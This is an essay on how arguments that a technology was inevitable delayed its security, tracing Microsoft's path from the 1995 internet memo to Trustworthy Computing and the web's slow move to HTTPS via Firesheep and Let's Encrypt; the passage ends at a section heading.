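# How claims that a technology was unstoppable affected its security: the web, industrial control, connected devices, the cloud and AI agents

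## What an inevitability argument says, and how it can delay security

In an inevitability argument, someone predicts that people will adopt a technology whatever anyone does, then uses that prediction to justify a decision about it. Promoters have argued this way about the early web, linking industrial machinery to office networks, internet-connected household devices, and moving company data to rented computers in "the cloud". They now argue this way about AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that work on tasks by taking actions through software tools.

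For security, the important decision is when to do the protective work. That work, such as testing access rules, takes time that a team could otherwise spend shipping the product. An organisation that accepts the inevitability argument changes its security posture (the protections it has in place and the risks it has chosen to accept) by launching with fewer protections and expecting to add the rest later. Whether the argument is sound is a separate question from whether it has caused such delays. Firms might have shipped early anyway for ordinary commercial reasons.

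### The premises

People seldom set the argument out in full. Written as a chain, it runs:

1. Adoption. People will adopt this technology whatever we do.
2. Delay. If we hold it back to secure it, we lose our position to someone else and prevent no harm.
3. Repair. We can add protection later at a bearable price.

Therefore we should release it now and secure it afterwards.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If adoption is certain but the maker loses nothing by waiting, a maker who expects everyone to own the product in ten years can spend six months on its security and still find customers. Certain demand is, if anything, a reason not to hurry. The pressure to hurry comes from rivals, as it did in Bill Gates's 1995 memo to Microsoft's executives about the internet. If adoption is certain and rivals are close, but nobody can fix the product after release, the maker cannot secure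 it afterwards and has to weigh lasting harm against a lost market. And if adoption is not certain, releasing the product helps bring it about, so holding back might prevent a good deal of harm.

Speakers often fail to separate these premises. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told US senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses used claims like Dally's to argue that limits on the spread of AI were neither possible nor desirable. Such claims support only the conclusion that limits are not possible. The conclusion that limits are not desirable needs a further premise, and Dally's was that the United States should preserve its lead.

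Leach sees a contradiction, since the witnesses called AI unstoppable but also fragile enough for regulation to stall it. The contradiction is weaker if the adoption and delay premises are considered separately, because a witness can believe both that the world will have AI regardless and that American firms might fall behind. But the case against regulation then depends on American firms' lead, and a senator can reasonably ask how much of that lead they would lose because of a particular safeguard.

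The repair premise is usually left unstated, but Adam Thierer states it openly in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, which argues for letting people try out new technologies by default. Thierer writes that problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later", unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. This position does not depend on inevitability. Dotson (2015) points out in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* that its supporters partly concede that a technology's consequences are uncertain, and trust people to adapt. The repair premise therefore needs its own evidence about what late fixes have cost and who paid for them. Thierer's exception also places the burden of proof on whoever foresees the harm, at the stage when harm is hardest to demonstrate.

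Even a correct prediction that people will adopt a technology leaves most of its design open. "People will adopt it" does not entail "people will adopt it in this form". For example, household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than natural gas, which *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) attributes to the electric power industry's influence over consumer choices decades earlier. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the spread of refrigerators without knowing which kind would win. Security depends almost entirely on the form. Even if millions of people will certainly buy internet-connected cameras, the manufacturer still has to decide whether every camera should leave the factory with the same password. The inevitability argument seems to follow because "it" means the technology in general in the premise and this year's product in the conclusion.

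### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

Shadow IT, employees' use of software that their employer has not approved, is a clear example. It is called shadow AI when the software is an AI service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on security, starts from something very like the adoption premise. It warned that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools", as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. According to Kelley Damore's summary of the same warning, the NCSC's figure for the share of UK employees who have used unapproved AI tools is 71%.

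That prediction is better supported than most forecasts of its kind because it is based on what people already do. The NCSC's *Shadow IT* guidance gives mundane reasons for the behaviour, such as too little storage space, no way to share data with a third party and no approved video-conferencing tool. It describes malice as rare.

From this, the agency argues for securing the technology first. If staff have taken up an unapproved messaging service, the NCSC's *Spotlight on shadow IT* recommends providing an approved and supported service that meets the same need. The agency gives similar advice on AI. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*, a simple ban is unlikely to work, and security teams should find out why people want the tools and offer secure alternatives where appropriate.

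This argument differs from the release-now argument because it assumes that harm is hard to repair afterwards. Once an employee has pasted a client list into a consumer chatbot, the provider may keep it or use it to improve the service, and the employer has lost much of its control over the information. That employees are almost certain to use chatbots is therefore a reason to have the safe version ready beforehand.

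People who believe AI's course is fixed also disagree about AI policy more broadly. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes three camps that share this belief: people who fear that AI could destroy humanity push for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars regard reform as futile. The shared belief therefore can't be used to determine which camp is right.

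### How executives have used the argument

*Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2004) is a close study of the inevitability argument in two corporate mergers, Qwest's purchase of the telephone company US West and AOL's purchase of Time Warner. It does not discuss security. It draws on nearly 250 news articles about the deals from 1998 to 2002, together with speeches, press releases and official statements. Analysts thought that Qwest, a five-year-old fibre-optic company, was a poor match for US West, which had 25 million customers and a history of more than 120 years. Opponents of the AOL deal feared it would harm competition.

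Leonardi and Jackson found three themes in what the executives said: technology changes society but is not shaped by it, its development and consequences are inevitable, and progress is indisputably good, so caution looks backward. A member of Qwest's board said of fibre optics, "We can't do anything to change it", and concluded that the company might as well profit. AOL's Steve Case added urgency, telling audiences that change was sometimes coming faster than public policy could follow. The leaders of AOL and Time Warner also argued that television, telephone and computer were converging anyway, but that convergence needed the merged company. Leonardi and Jackson call this argument curious.

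They call the result discursive closure, the communication scholar Deetz's term for ways of talking that suppress a conflict before anyone has argued it through. One of Deetz's mechanisms, pacification, applies well to security decisions. The speaker appears to engage with an objection but steers the discussion from things people can change to things they cannot. For example, someone asks when a product will have encryption and is told how fast the market is moving.

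The study shows how leaders use the argument but does not measure its effect. Leonardi and Jackson write as though closure had occurred, but they examined public statements and did not survey the regulators, employees or shareholders who heard them. They also drew their themes from earlier writing on the history of technology and then used them to interpret the merger coverage. This method is a sound way to show that the themes were present, but it cannot establish how much of the executives' case depended on them.

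The hearings Leach studied give slightly better evidence of an effect, because they include senators' responses. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the experts' call for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach interprets this as the logic of inevitability shaping how a legislator sees his job. That may be right, but Blumenthal could also have said it because he knew a pause didn't have the votes.

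### Technological determinism and the historians' objection

Scholars call the idea behind the adoption premise technological determinism. It includes the belief that technology develops along its own path, with newer devices replacing older ones in a set order, and the belief that technologies then change society in predictable ways. An inevitability argument about release relies mainly on the first belief. Some people go further and hold that because something is technically possible, we ought to do it, must do it or eventually will. This doctrine is called the technological imperative.

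The idea that technology follows a set path has some merit. A guide from Aberystwyth University notes that many theorists cite simultaneous invention, in which people in widely separated places invent the same thing at about the same time. If it hardly matters who the inventor is, then perhaps no one's choices affect the path technology takes.

Historians answer that many promising inventions failed. If the imperative held, Dotson observes, every economically feasible technology would exist. Technologies that succeeded also had help. Dotson cites Hamilton's work on American farming, where promoters in the mid-twentieth century used the word "agribusiness" to present centralised, industrial agriculture as the next stage of development, which helped to justify the government policies that brought it about. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability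 and the Need for Courage*, explains that we easily miss such choices because we see only the results and assume that no other path led to the present.

This is a strong case against the claim that a technology will be adopted "whatever anyone does", but a weaker one against the claim that it will be adopted "whatever we do". A single hospital or small software firm cannot steer a national market, and learning that an industry once made choices doesn't change that. The political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar complaint some 25 years ago, which the historian G. Pascal Zachary revives in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). Winner judged the scholars' methods useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" for present ones. So the adoption premise can be false of a society and roughly true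 of one small firm within it. The larger a company's share of the market, the less it can rely on the premise, because its own release makes up a good part of the adoption it predicts.

A belief that a trend is inevitable can matter even if it is false. MIT Technology Review warned that if everyone thinks a trend is inescapable, it probably will become so, because the people who might have contested it see no point. The example came from privacy, where a *Forbes* report on tracking devices raised the prospect of Orwell's *1984* but called for neither new laws nor stronger citizen action, and concluded, "Let the chips fall where they may." The same belief could delay security if customers and regulators drop demands they think are hopeless.

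Believing that a technology is inevitable also benefits the people who make decisions about it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it relieves those who believe it of responsibility. The Convivial Society adds that some people who say AI is inevitable still use money and power to make it so, and cites Ohio State University's mandate to use AI as an example of manufactured inevitability.

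### The Collingridge dilemma and the price of waiting

Most of the literature on the repair premise goes back to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

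Collingridge's example, retold in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), was the car. In 1908 designers could easily have changed the car, but nobody could anticipate the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. Now everyone can see the trouble, but the car is hard to change because many other technologies have come to depend on it and would have to change too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also describes a political side to entrenchment, in which groups with an interest in keeping the technology have gathered around it and obstruct control.

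Repair becomes more expensive as adoption grows. So if promoters are right that the technology will spread, which is their first premise, they have less reason to rely on their third, that it can be released now and repaired later.

They can use the dilemma itself to reply that if nobody can foresee the harms, nobody knows what to protect against, and months spent guessing are wasted. Croy objects that ignorance is rarely so complete. Nobody in 1990 could predict everything that would follow from an electric car, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Most security problems can also be partly foreseen. An engineer who connects a pump to a network cannot know who will attack it or how, but does know that strangers may now be able to reach it.

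Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be discovered quickly and fixed at little expense. Genus and Stirling explain that he called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its control cost, and that he preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody knows the control cost in advance. They also report his view that competition gets in the way, because it narrows the options and makes the people involved less critical. Keeping decisions easy to correct has drawbacks, however. Croy points out that a developer cannot put everything into catching errors, that the errors may turn out to be trivial, and that in a race it can be reasonable to proceed less flexibly. This objection is fair, and it also means that "a bearable price" is an estimate, which somebody should have to produce before release.

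In security, a retrofit is a protection added to a system after it is in wide use. An example from building is putting sprinklers into an occupied block of flats, where a plumber has to open ceilings with the residents at home because the builder didn't run the pipes before closing them. A secure default is a protective setting that is on unless someone turns it off, like a front door that locks itself when it shuts. That lock is easy to fit before anyone moves in, but tenants who are used to going out without keys will complain about it, and some will wedge the door open.

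Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions needed for its current task. A hotel key card, for example, opens only the guest's own room, and only until checkout. The rule makes mistakes easier to correct, in Collingridge's sense, because a lost card exposes only one room for a few nights.

An external cost is harm that a decision causes to people other than those who made it. For example, a tenant who props open the street door to avoid hunting for keys may lose nothing, while a burglar walks in and robs the flat upstairs. The economic explanation of insecurity starts from the observation that a company can easily call later repair costs bearable when its customers or strangers will pay them.

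## Microsoft and the internet, 1995 to 2004

Gates (1995), who ran Microsoft, ranked the internet as the most important development since IBM introduced its PC in 1981. He did so in *The Internet Tidal Wave*, a memo to the company's senior managers dated 26 May 1995. He argued that the PC had real flaws and that companies often had good reasons to fight it, but that they failed because its popularity "overcame any weaknesses that resisters identified". In a passage about faster networks, he added that "all we can do is get involved and take advantage". Petri's *20 Years Later* (2015) reprints the whole memo.

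This is an almost pure example of the adoption premise. The PC comparison is also easy to take too far. A flaw that doesn't stop people from buying a product can still harm them once they own it, so the PC's success didn't show that its flaws had stopped mattering.

Microsoft's urgency came from its rivals. Netscape's browser had 70% of usage, which let Netscape decide which extensions to the web would catch on. Gates had browsed for ten hours without finding a single Word document. He believed that once people settle on a file format, a competing format can hardly catch up, so Microsoft might never recover from a late start. He therefore told every product team to "go overboard on Internet features".

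Gates called for more work on security in the memo and did not tell anyone to postpone it. In a paragraph about servers, he wrote that Microsoft's plans for security "need to be strengthened". In another, about letting web pages send program code to a user's computer, he asked for a security approach that would keep this from becoming "a virus hole". Near the end, he admitted that the electronic world would require more work on security and other technologies than Microsoft was planning.

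Gates had therefore foreseen the risk quite specifically. But his order about features applied to every product plan, while his remarks about security appeared in long lists of tasks for particular teams. He also did not say which should take priority when a team had time for only one, a question he answered in 2002.

### What Microsoft shipped

ActiveX was Microsoft's technology for sending program code to users. An ActiveX control is a small program that a web page can ask the browser to download and install. Once the browser or the user approves it, it runs directly on the computer and, according to Microsoft's *Designing Secure ActiveX Controls*, "can do anything the user can do", including deleting files and installing other software. ActiveX was insecure by design, since this weakness was a documented feature rather than a coding error. Java, Sun Microsystems' competing technology,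 ran downloaded programs in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which they could not reach the user's files.

Instead of a sandbox, Microsoft offered Authenticode, a system of digital signatures that identified an ActiveX control's publisher and confirmed that nobody had altered the control since it was signed. Once accepted, the control ran with all the user's privileges.

In early 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a group of German hackers, demonstrated the danger of ActiveX on national television. *ActiveX used as hacking tool* (Wingfield, 1997) describes how the club's control searched a computer for the finance program Quicken and added a bank transfer to it. The money would leave the next time the user logged on to the bank, without the usual PIN. Cornelius Willis, a Microsoft product manager, commented that "you cannot take candy from strangers".

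Brad Silverberg, a senior vice president, gave a fuller defence in a letter in RISKS Digest (1997). He pointed out that the club had not signed its control, and that Internet Explorer 3.0 refused unsigned controls at its default security level. He also argued that most useful programs need broad access to the computer, and that people should be as cautious online as they are elsewhere. That month Microsoft (1997) launched a website and mailing lists to teach users about the risk. The default level was a secure one, but it protected people only from unsigned code.

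The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten explained in the same issue why a signature proves little. A reputable publisher can unknowingly pass on a virus or lose control of the keys it signs with. Tracing the culprit may also fail, because a hostile program can wait several days and then erase the disk, along with the evidence.

Three years later the CERT Coordination Center, a security response group at Carnegie Mellon University, brought twenty experts together to assess the danger. *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) supports Microsoft on one point, reporting that very few openly malicious controls existed. The experts worried more about attackers exploiting flaws in legitimate controls. A control's signature stays valid after someone discovers a flaw in the control, so an attacker can offer the old version to anyone who trusts its publisher. Internet Explorer's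 settings were also crude, because a user who wanted to run one control marked unsafe for use by web page scripts had to permit all controls marked that way.

The experts advised organisations to manage this risk rather than try to avoid it, partly because many already needed ActiveX for essential work. In Collingridge's terms, the technology had become entrenched.

Microsoft's server software had a different weakness. Some versions of Windows came with Internet Information Services (IIS), a program for running websites, already switched on. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) says that installing the IIS web server also installed a server for transferring files and another for Gopher, an older rival of the web. Each service that listens for connections gives strangers another program to send hostile data to, even if the owner never uses it.

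### Code Red and Nimda

Code Red, which appeared in July 2001, was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. It exploited a buffer overflow in IIS. In a buffer overflow, a program accepts more data than it has reserved memory for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, where an attacker can plant instructions. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who exploited the flaw would gain complete control of the machine.

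The security firm eEye published the flaw on 18 June, and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked the worm that exploited it by recording attempts to contact nonexistent machines on networks they monitored. The original worm spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses. On 19 July, 23 days after the patch, someone released a version that chose different random addresses on each machine. It infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours and, at its peak, over 2,000 a minute.

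Default settings help explain why so few people had installed the patch, since people are unlikely to look for a patch to a program they don't know they have. Moore and his colleagues noticed that the number of active infected machines rose sharply at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Companies do not usually turn off their web servers at night, so the researchers suspected that these were office desktop computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. They questioned the wisdom of enabling software without telling the user.

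The researchers also tested random samples of the infected machines to see how many had the patch. In late July, despite heavy news coverage, the share grew by only about 1.5% a day. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm began spreading again on 1 August. By mid-August, owners had patched about 66% of the machines in Britain but only 13% of those in China. Experts' machines were infected too, and the subnets with the most machines infected at once belonged to Microsoft.

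The consultancy Computer Economics roughly estimated the cost of Code Red and its successors at $2.6 billion. Much of the harm was clearly an external cost. The worm's traffic crashed or restarted some routers, printers and modems that it could not infect, and its author had programmed it to flood the White House website.

Nimda followed on 18 September 2001. The CERT advisory reproduced in AusCERT's *ESB 2001.401* (2001) lists several ways it spread, including e-mail, shared folders, web pages on infected servers and another flaw in IIS. Nimda also searched for back doors, hidden ways into a machine left by earlier attackers. Code Red II, an unrelated worm from August, had installed many of these. CERT/CC (2001) explained that some e-mail programs could launch the infected attachment automatically because they used older versions of Internet Explorer to display messages. According to reports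 at the time, Nimda infected more than a million computers.

Neither worm needed ActiveX. Gates had warned in 1995 about downloaded code, but Code Red spread through server software, an area where he had said Microsoft's security plans needed strengthening.

### The 2002 memo and the halt

By January 2002 the press was treating security flaws as a threat to Microsoft's growth. In *Security Flaws May Be Pitfall for Microsoft*, Menn (2002) wrote that the company had spent a decade cramming in features at the expense of protection. The next day, 15 January, Gates sent all employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wrote that "we need to choose security" whenever a team faced a choice between adding a feature and fixing a security problem.

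Gates had also changed his mind about whether poor security could make Microsoft lose customers, though he argued on commercial grounds in both memos. In 1995 he had expected popularity to overcome a technology's weaknesses. Now he warned that people would not be willing, or able, to use Microsoft's other work unless its products were trustworthy, and he described companies that were slow to take up online business because the available systems weren't good enough.

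Several people at Microsoft trace the change to the worms. Michael Howard, a security engineer there, recalls in Microsoft's twentieth-anniversary account that Code Red and Nimda made some customers reconsider using IIS. Craig Mundie, the company's chief technical officer for strategy and policy, told a security audience that the worms and the terrorist attacks of September 2001 had together produced a demand for change that Microsoft had never seen before (Mundie 2002, *RSA 2002 Conference*). He overstated this a little, since he said in the same speech that Outlook customers had asked for help against e-mail viruses almost two years earlier.

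Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told DevX that the company had set up a team in early 2000, before the memo, to remove security flaws from its products. The specialists lacked the authority to stop other people's work. Howard, who belonged to the team, says that advising product groups one at a time worked well but could not cover the whole company.

The memo gave them that authority. Microsoft ordered 8,500 engineers to stop writing new code and search the existing Windows code for flaws. Gates said in July 2002 that managers had planned for 30 days, but the work took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million (InternetNews, *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*, which misdates the memo to January 2001). For Windows Server 2003, the next server version, the halt lasted 10 to 12 weeks, according to Thurrott's *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*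 (2002). The company also gave nearly 10,000 developers boot-camp training (TechSpective, *The Business World Owes a Lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing*, 2014).

Microsoft could easily afford the halt, which cost $100 million. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) compared that with the company's profit for a single quarter, which was more than $1.5 billion. Computer Economics estimated that Code Red and its successors had cost everyone about 26 times as much as the halt. These comparisons somewhat understate what Microsoft spent, because the $100 million leaves out the years of security work that followed.

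### Making the review permanent

Microsoft then turned the emergency review into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle, described in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005). When a team starts planning a product, a central security group assigns it an adviser. During design, the team does threat modelling, in which engineers list what the software has to protect, how an attacker could reach it and how likely each attack is, then choose countermeasures. While the team writes the code, automated tools scan it for common errors, and testers feed the program malformed data to see whether it fails. Before release, the central group does its own review, and if it finds a pattern of flaws, the team has to address the cause.

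During the 2002 halt, engineers had fitted much of this into a couple of months, on a version of Windows Server that was complete enough for outside testing. Lipner and Howard report that the security group considered threat modelling the most valuable step and had little faith that hiring experts to attack a finished product would make it secure. By 2005 Microsoft was requiring the process for any software that was used by businesses, handled personal data or connected to the internet.

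Under the process, products should also ship with rarely used features turned off, and programs should run with the least privilege they need, because some flaws will survive. If Microsoft had applied these rules before 2001, Code Red would have infected far fewer web servers, even with the overflow still in the code.

Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in 2004, brought a similar protection to computers that people already owned. Since its release in 2001, Windows XP had included a basic firewall, which blocks connections that the user hasn't asked for. According to Mundie, Microsoft had struggled over whether to turn it on automatically because doing so could break customers' applications. Service Pack 2 turned it on by default, so it also protected people who had never heard of a firewall.

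### Did it work?

Two more worms hit Microsoft's customers after the halt. In January 2003 Slammer attacked SQL Server, the company's database software, and in August Blaster attacked Windows. This was partly because most customers were still running older products. When Windows Server 2003 went on sale that April, MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that server systems built under the new policy would take several years to make up even half of those in use, and that desktop computers would take longer. But the age of the installed software does not show that the reviewed products would have resisted the same attacks.

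The best evidence on the reviewed products comes from security bulletins, in which Microsoft announces flaws and their patches. Microsoft counted 40 bulletins rated critical or important for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days on sale, and 9 for Windows Server 2003 over the same period. Critics objected that the company had used a different rating scale in 2000. In Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), an employee replied that the comparison applied the newer scale to both products. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives a later count of 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 Server and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a smaller fall of about 60%.

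The result for IIS is more informative because Code Red had attacked it. Lipner and Howard report that the version in Windows Server 2003 needed one security bulletin in its first two years, for a component Microsoft no longer installed by default. Microsoft later said that Windows Vista was on course to have about half as many vulnerabilities as Windows XP Service Pack 2, even though Vista contained more code.

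All these figures come from Microsoft, and they count only the flaws that people found, so they depend on how hard people looked. The halt itself may have pushed the number up for a time. Thurrott noted that by mid-September 2002 the company had issued 48 bulletins and was on track to pass its record of 60 from the year before. Bulletin counts also don't measure how many computers attackers infected. Lipner and Howard called firm conclusions "premature", although they found the early results encouraging. A real improvement is still likely, because the fall is large and the IIS result relates closely to the original problem.

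Some outsiders were less impressed. An editorial in USENIX's *Musings* (2020) concluded of the 2002 effort that "It didn't work", because administrators still had to install patches constantly, though it conceded that the rampage of worms that had prompted the effort slowed down. James Forshaw, an independent researcher who has looked for flaws in Windows since about the time of the memo, says in Microsoft's anniversary account that exploitable bugs are harder to find than they were, but there are more places to look. Microsoft itself began another security programme in 2023 after failures in its cloud services.

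*Results, Not Resolutions*, published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website the week after the memo, is a stricter test because it set out in advance what Microsoft should do. It called for products to install as few features as possible by default, for servers to run without full administrator privileges, and for sandboxes to replace signatures as protection against downloaded code. Microsoft made good progress on default features, as IIS shows.

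Microsoft moved more slowly on ActiveX. In a June 2004 note, preserved on a Mozilla wiki, CERT named ActiveX among several Internet Explorer technologies with significant vulnerabilities and listed using a different browser as one remedy. Internet Explorer 7 eventually disabled many controls until the user chose to allow them, according to Microsoft's *ActiveX Security*. This default was safer, but users still had to judge which controls to trust.

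Microsoft was right to resist one piece of advice on Schneier's site, which was to drop its plans for automatic updates until it could deliver them securely and reliably. Gates wanted customers to receive fixes automatically. The caution was reasonable, since a faulty or forged update could damage millions of machines at once. But Code Red had already shown that many machines stay unpatched when each owner has to notice that they need a patch.

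## Encrypting the web after it had grown

Each site's owner had to adopt encryption separately, so no single company could encrypt the web the way Microsoft could rewrite its own server software and turn on its own firewall. Netscape, the browser company that worried Gates in 1995, had introduced encrypted web connections in 1994, but most desktop browsing did not use them until about 2016.

### What plain HTTP exposes

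HTTP is the set of rules that browsers and web servers use to exchange pages. Without encryption, it sends everything as readable text. Anyone who controls a machine along the way, such as a café's wireless router or an internet provider's equipment, can read what a visitor types and alter the page that comes back. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) describes how governments have used this weakness to spy on or censor their citizens, internet providers have used it to insert advertisements into other people's pages, and network devices have added malicious code.

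HTTPS sends HTTP messages through an encrypted connection. Netscape called the protocol that sets up this connection SSL, and later versions are called TLS. According to *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), machines between the browser and the site can no longer read or change the messages, and the browser can verify that it has reached the site it asked for. An eavesdropper can often still see the site's name and how much data passes, and HTTPS does not fix flaws in the site's own code.

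Encryption is of little use if the visitor is connected to an impostor, so the site has to prove its identity with a certificate. This is a digital document in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name, such as example.com. The server then proves that it holds the matching secret key. Browsers come with a list of authorities to trust. An authority usually signs sites' certificates with an intermediate key that its main key has signed, so the browser has to check a chain of signatures.

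A browser accepts a certificate for any site from any authority on its list, so one careless or compromised authority endangers every site. *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026), from APNIC, the organisation that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, gives the example of DigiNotar. Outsiders obtained DigiNotar certificates that they could use to intercept Gmail traffic. A valid certificate also doesn't show that a site's owner is honest, because a fraudster who registers a name resembling a bank's can get one for it.

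### Fifteen years of partial encryption

For roughly its first fifteen years, HTTPS mainly protected payments and passwords, partly because of the price of certificates. In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering a single domain, according to Aas and colleagues, and $766 for one that also covered its subdomains. A shop that took card payments could easily justify $178, but a volunteer-run forum would have struggled to. One authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged owners to cancel them, which became a problem when the Heartbleed flaw forced many sites to do so.

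Getting and renewing a certificate also took work. The site's administrator had to generate a key, write a request, prove control of the domain, wait (sometimes for days) and edit the server's configuration, then repeat the process about a year later. In usability tests, installation alone often took administrators more than an hour. A 2013 study cited by Aas and colleagues found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and that owners had let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse.

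Many operators also believed that encryption used too much computing power. It does require extra arithmetic, and the browser and server must exchange extra messages, which delays the page. Google (2008) gave this delay as its reason for encrypting Gmail's login page but leaving encryption of the mail itself optional. Until 2000, US export rules restricted strong encryption in software sold abroad, so browser makers gave foreign users versions with much shorter keys. Those rules may have slowed the adoption of HTTPS in the 1990s, but they cannot explain why most sites still lacked it in 2010.

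Few people seem to have argued openly that the web had to grow first and encrypt later. The nearest thing to that argument is a July 2008 message to a mailing list of network operators, in which Matthew Petach said that full-time encryption was easier for a service with few users, and that its cost grew with the user base, "often outpacing the revenue benefit it brings". Giagnocavo (2008), quoting the message, replied that some processors could already encrypt at virtually no penalty. Petach's remark hardly supports delaying encryption, since it implies that adding it becomes more expensive with every new user. The delay looks more like the result of many separate decisions about money and speed than of an argument that the web's growth was inevitable.

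### Gmail and Firesheep

In June 2009, 38 researchers and academics asked Google's chief executive to turn on HTTPS by default for Gmail, Docs and Calendar. One signatory complained in *Open letter to Google* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2009) that Google had hidden the existing options where few people would find them. Whitten replied for Google the same day, in *HTTPS security for web applications* (2009), that the additional cost "isn't holding us back" but that Google wanted to test whether encryption made mail slower. Whitten also pointed out that free, always-on HTTPS was unusual among e-mail services. Seven months later, Google made HTTPS the default for Gmail (Schillace, *Default https access for Gmail*, 2010).

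Google's engineers then reported in *Overclocking SSL* (ImperialViolet, 2010) that the change had required no additional machines or special hardware. On the servers that handled users' connections, encryption took less than 1% of the processor load and added less than 2% to network traffic. A small site without Google's carefully tuned software might not have matched these figures, but it would also have had far fewer connections to handle. Delay was a less settled question than computing power, because setting up a new connection still took two extra round trips between browser and server. Google was working on ways to reduce them.

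Other large sites still encrypted only the login. After a user logs in, the server gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends with every later request to identify the user. On an open wireless network, anyone nearby can copy an unencrypted cookie and use the account. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser that automated this attack. According to the release announcement, codebutler's *Firesheep* (2010), the attacker clicked a button and waited for the names and photos of people on the same network to appear, then double-clicked on one to be logged in as that person.

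codebutler's *Firesheep, a day later* (2010) dates tools and papers on the attack to 2004 or earlier. Butler's program made the attack possible without any skill. By December people had downloaded it 919,997 times, according to Butler and Gallagher's *Firesheep* (2010).

Leaving out encryption harmed users, who could do little if a site did not offer it, while the site's owner lost almost nothing until the press took an interest. It is hard to say how much Firesheep changed this. In 2015, five years after its release, 55% to 70% of page loads still used plain HTTP. Bad publicity and Google's figures could persuade a large company with its own engineers, but they did not make certificates cheaper or easier to install for everyone else.

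### Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that issues free certificates automatically. Two groups had been working on the idea separately, one at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the other at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In May 2013 they began working together and founded a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the service.

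Getting browsers to trust the new certificate authority was one of the hardest parts. It can take years for most devices in use to recognise a new authority, and buying an established authority's main key would have cost an estimated $1 million to $8 million. ISRG instead persuaded an existing authority, IdenTrust, to vouch for its keys. The service opened to the public on 3 December 2015.

Aas and colleagues describe how a server gets a certificate without human help:

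1. A program on the web server registers with Let's Encrypt by sending a public key, which identifies it from then on.
2. The program sends an order listing the domain names that the certificate should cover.
3. For each name, Let's Encrypt generates a random token and sends it back with a choice of tests.
4. In the most common test, the program places a file containing the token at a set address on the site.
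5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. Only someone who controls the site should have been able to put it there.
6. The program sends a formal certificate request, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate.

The program renews a certificate by repeating the process. Let's Encrypt made its certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage people to automate renewal instead of doing it by hand every three months. Certbot, a popular program for obtaining and renewing certificates, also edits the server's configuration and undoes its changes if a check fails. Some hosting companies obtain certificates for all their customers, who don't need to know that certificates exist.

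Automation also led to new mistakes. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that on many shared hosting services, a customer could pass one of the tests for someone else's domain. Let's Encrypt disabled the test immediately and later replaced it.

Let's Encrypt cost little to run. In *What It Costs to Run Let's Encrypt*, Aas (2016) put spending at about $2.0 million for 2016 and the 2017 budget at $2.91 million, including $2.06 million for staff. At the average 2015 price, that budget would have bought about 16,000 certificates, while Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active in January 2017. ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018 and expected to spend $3.3 million in 2019, not counting donated services. Downey, writing for Dell, which supplies some of the hardware, later put the annual cost at $3 million to $4 million, by which time the service had secured 275 million sites.

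Corporate sponsors provided 83% of ISRG's funding in 2018. ISRG's *Public benefit Internet infrastructure is not a “one-and-done” project* lists Google, Mozilla, Cisco and Akamai among the early sponsors. These companies could afford to pay for everyone, and several offer products that work better on a safer web. The budget doesn't include the hours site owners spent converting old pages, which nobody seems to have added up.

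### How much of the web changed

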